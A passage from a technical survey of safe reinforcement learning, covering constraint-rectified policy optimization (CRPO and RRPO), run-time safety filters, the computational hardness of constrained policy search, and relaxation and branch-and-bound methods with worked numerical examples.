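In these results, "no violation" means only that the policy an algorithm returns stays within the limit on average. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of policies, some of which may break the limit. Liu, Li and Yang's agent may also break the limit while it learns. To encourage exploration, their algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, then lowers the limit to compensate.

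Since an agent with no prior knowledge can't guarantee safety from its first episode, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase. The probability that every later policy has an expected cost within the limits can be set to any value below one. If the phase lasts 1,000 episodes and each exceeds the limits by at most 10, the total violation is at most 10,000, however long the agent then runs. The final policy is also safe, because the algorithm averages over a convex set of safe solutions.

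*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that the designer knows some safe policies. The agent samples several models of its environment that fit the data and uses them to decide which policies are safe. With high probability, the known policies pass this test in every episode, so the agent always has a safe choice. It may still have to stop learning when none of these policies meets the algorithm's requirement for exploration.

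### Alternating between reward and repair

Primal-only methods change the policy directly, without multipliers. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) introduced constraint-rectified policy optimization, which estimates the current policy's reward and costs before each update. If every cost is within its limit plus a tolerance η, the algorithm takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it picks a cost that exceeds this threshold and takes a step to reduce it.

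In the one-state example, with a limit of 0.3 and a tolerance of η = 0.02, the algorithm raises the share of risky actions until its cost estimate passes 0.32, then lowers the share. This tolerance relaxes the limit. A designer who needs the estimated cost to stay within 0.3 would have to set the limit to 0.28.

CRPO starts reducing a policy's cost as soon as the estimated cost is too high and stops as soon as it is low enough. Primal-dual methods react more slowly because their multiplier takes time to rise and fall. At the end, CRPO draws one policy at random from those that passed the cost check. Each of these policies meets the constraint on its own, up to the tolerance and estimation error, whereas in an ordinary primal-dual mixture cautious policies can offset unsafe ones.

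Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, the loss of reward and the constraint violation are both on the order of 1/√T. For policies that use function approximation, the violation bound for the primal-dual method they compare with falls only as 1/T^(1/4). Under that bound, reaching a violation of 0.01 takes on the order of 10⁸ updates instead of 10⁴.

Because primal-only methods don't use the dual problem, a positive duality gap doesn't by itself prevent them from finding the best safe policy. Ma and colleagues, whose maintenance example has such a gap, adapted CRPO to uncertain dynamics. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), evaluates reward and constraints in their worst cases. It also keeps a reward floor:

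- If a constraint falls short by more than the tolerance, RRPO improves that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but reward is too far below the floor, it improves reward.
- If both are acceptable, it stores the policy and resets the floor to that policy's reward.

As written, the last step leaves the policy unchanged, so with exact estimates the algorithm would never improve it again. An implementation also needs a reward step at that point.

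RRPO's guarantee includes an error that more training doesn't remove. The bounds on lost reward and on violation are both of order 1/√T plus a constant proportional to c, the largest difference between the possible transition probabilities. In the maintenance example, c is 0.5, so the constant may be large. Ma and colleagues added the constant after a public review discussion exposed a mistake in their first proof. They cite another method that converges to the exact optimum, but it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates instead of 1/ε².

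The researchers first compared RRPO with ordinary CRPO on a 4-by-6 grid where a short path to the target ran close to hazards. Moves were reliable in training but could slip in testing. RRPO learned the longer, safer path and CRPO the shorter one. In Mountain Car, a task in which a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, both methods reached the goal under normal conditions, but RRPO had much lower safety costs when gravity was 20 percent higher. These tests show that planning for the worst case is useful, but not whether avoiding multipliers helps, because CRPO doesn't use them either.

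A third test, on a simulated running robot with an energy limit, is more informative because all the methods accounted for uncertainty. The robot ran fastest under a policy gradient method without constraints, but it exceeded the energy limit. RRPO met the limit and earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method. This is only one task, and RRPO's higher reward could come from tuning rather than the duality gap. Replacing RRPO's choice of the best stored policy with CRPO's random draw made the final reward vary much more.

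### Correcting actions at run time

A safety filter checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces unsafe ones. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would make it impossible to stay safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a filter need not reduce the best achievable performance. The agent stays safe throughout training, and a policy that is optimal with the filter is also optimal for the original safety problem.

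The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, which in practice requires an accurate model of what the agent can still avoid. For the car that needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, a perfect filter applies full braking 40 meters from the wall. On a wet road, where the car brakes at 4 meters per second squared instead of 5, the same filter lets it hit the wall at about 9 meters per second. A filter designed for the wet road would start braking at 50 meters, which is 10 meters earlier than necessary on a dry one.

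Some systems have no perfect filter. If wind gusts can be arbitrarily strong, for example, there may be no filter that can guarantee a drone will never hit a nearby wall. The guarantee also depends on keeping the same filter after training. The agent may have learned to propose dangerous actions because the filter always replaced them, so removing the filter could make the policy unsafe.

### When exact solutions are hard to compute

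Even with a perfect model, finding the best safe policy can be computationally hard. Linear programming can find the best policy under limits on expected cost, but only if policies may randomize. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one constraint. McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that with two constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. Finding the best policy under chance, almost-sure or anytime constraints is NP-hard even when policies may randomize.

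Approximate solutions are often easier to find than exact ones. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an approximation scheme for deterministic policies with one limit on expected, almost-sure or anytime cost. The scheme gets within any chosen tolerance ε of the optimal reward, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

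With several limits, the approximation has to relax safety rather than reward. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for anytime constraints in general, even finding a nontrivial approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. For a broad class of costs, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time if the running total may exceed the budget by ε. McMahan's 2025 algorithm extends this to chance constraints, several expected-cost limits and combinations of different types, as long as the number of constraints is fixed. It loses no reward compared with the true optimum but may exceed the limits by ε.

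The algorithm gives the agent a budget and lets it divide what remains after each action among the possible next states. Suppose a robot has an expected-cost budget of 25, its next action costs 5, and two next states are equally likely. It can assign each state a budget of 20, or one state 40 and the other none, because both choices average 20. Choosing the best division is as hard as the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. McMahan rounds partial costs to a grid and loosens the budget slightly so that rounding doesn't exclude a safe policy. A finer grid reduces how far the policy can exceed the original budget, but takes longer to compute.

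For a chance constraint, ε loosens both the budget and the probability. If the original rule allows total cost to exceed 25 with probability at most 0.1 percent, then with ε = 0.01 the approximate rule allows it to exceed 25.01 with probability up to 1.1 percent, eleven times the original limit. The increase is small only if ε is much smaller than the probability originally permitted.

A designer could lower the limits by ε in advance so that the result meets the original limits. But with deterministic policies, this can reduce the reward far more than the size of ε suggests. If the warehouse robot may scrape the shelves twice per run, it can take the fast route and earn 10. Lowering the limit to 1.9 leaves only the slow route, which earns 4. If the robot could choose its route at random and the limit applied to average scrapes, it would still earn 9.7.

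Better algorithms can remove some of these losses. For example, they cut the number of samples needed for zero violation from 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε². But they can't remove the dependence on slack, and no polynomial-time algorithm can exactly solve all the NP-hard problems above unless P = NP. The designer can instead change the problem, for example by allowing randomization or a small violation. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a solver may still find the exact answer to a particular problem.

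### Tighter relaxations and branch and bound

Branch and bound is a standard way to search for an exact answer. It splits the problem into cases and relaxes each one to get a lower bound on the objective. If a case's bound is higher than the objective value of a known safe solution, that case can't contain a better one, so the solver discards it. It keeps splitting the remaining cases until the lowest bound among them is close enough to the objective value of the best safe solution found.

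In the disk problem, any safe path must cross the line x = 0 either at y ≥ 1 or at y ≤ −1. With no other obstacle constraint, the shortest path in each case consists of two straight segments that meet at the top or bottom of the disk, with total length 2√5, about 4.47. Splitting the problem into these two cases raises the lower bound from 4 to 4.47, close to the true optimum of 4.51. The new bound guarantees that the safe path of length 4.83 is at most 8 percent longer than the optimum, compared with 21 percent before the split. The relaxed paths still cut slightly into the disk, so they are not safe.

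The number of cases can grow quickly. With 20 pillars and two ways around each, there are about a million combinations. Tighter relaxations help because they let the solver discard more cases early.

McCormick relaxation, a common method for products such as xy, replaces the product with a new variable and bounds it with linear inequalities. In the warehouse aisle example, the probability of harm is xy. If x and y each range from 0 to 1, then at x = y = 1/2 the relaxation allows a harm probability of 0, although the true value is 1/4. Splitting the range of x in half halves the largest possible error. Semidefinite relaxations, which represent all the products together in a matrix, are often tighter but produce larger problems.

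In *Semidefinite Relaxations for Collision-Free Motion Planning*, Parrilo and Tedrake (2026) study such a relaxation for a point robot among spherical obstacles. They prove that solving it is equivalent to finding the best path in a space that may have more dimensions. A single disk in the plane becomes a ball, and going around the ball takes the same detour as going around the disk. But a long row of touching disks no longer blocks the robot, which can pass over it in the third dimension, so the bound is loose. The method reliably found locally optimal paths and was 10 to 100 times faster than two standard nonlinear solvers.

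Liu, Yan and colleagues trained a neural network to choose a relaxation for each nonconvex term in a problem. The network can choose only from rewrites that preserve the lower bound, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but not invalid. On 241 quadratic problems not used in training, the bounds were on average 13.5 percent tighter than with McCormick relaxation alone, though the relaxed problems had nearly three times as many variables. Compared with full semidefinite relaxations, the bounds were on average 3.7 percent looser, with 35 percent fewer variables.

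They also compared their bounds with those that two leading solvers, Gurobi and SCIP, compute before branching. The learned relaxations were tighter than Gurobi's on 54 percent of the problems and looser on 17 percent. Against SCIP, they were tighter on 49 percent and looser on 37 percent. The comparison doesn't show which approach would finish first, since both solvers then improve their bounds by branching.

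One application was to estimate the positions of sensors with the smallest possible error. The solvers' best solution had an objective value of 6.99. The McCormick bound of 6.25 shows that a better solution could improve on this by at most about 11 percent, and the learned bound of 6.81 lowers that limit to less than 3 percent.
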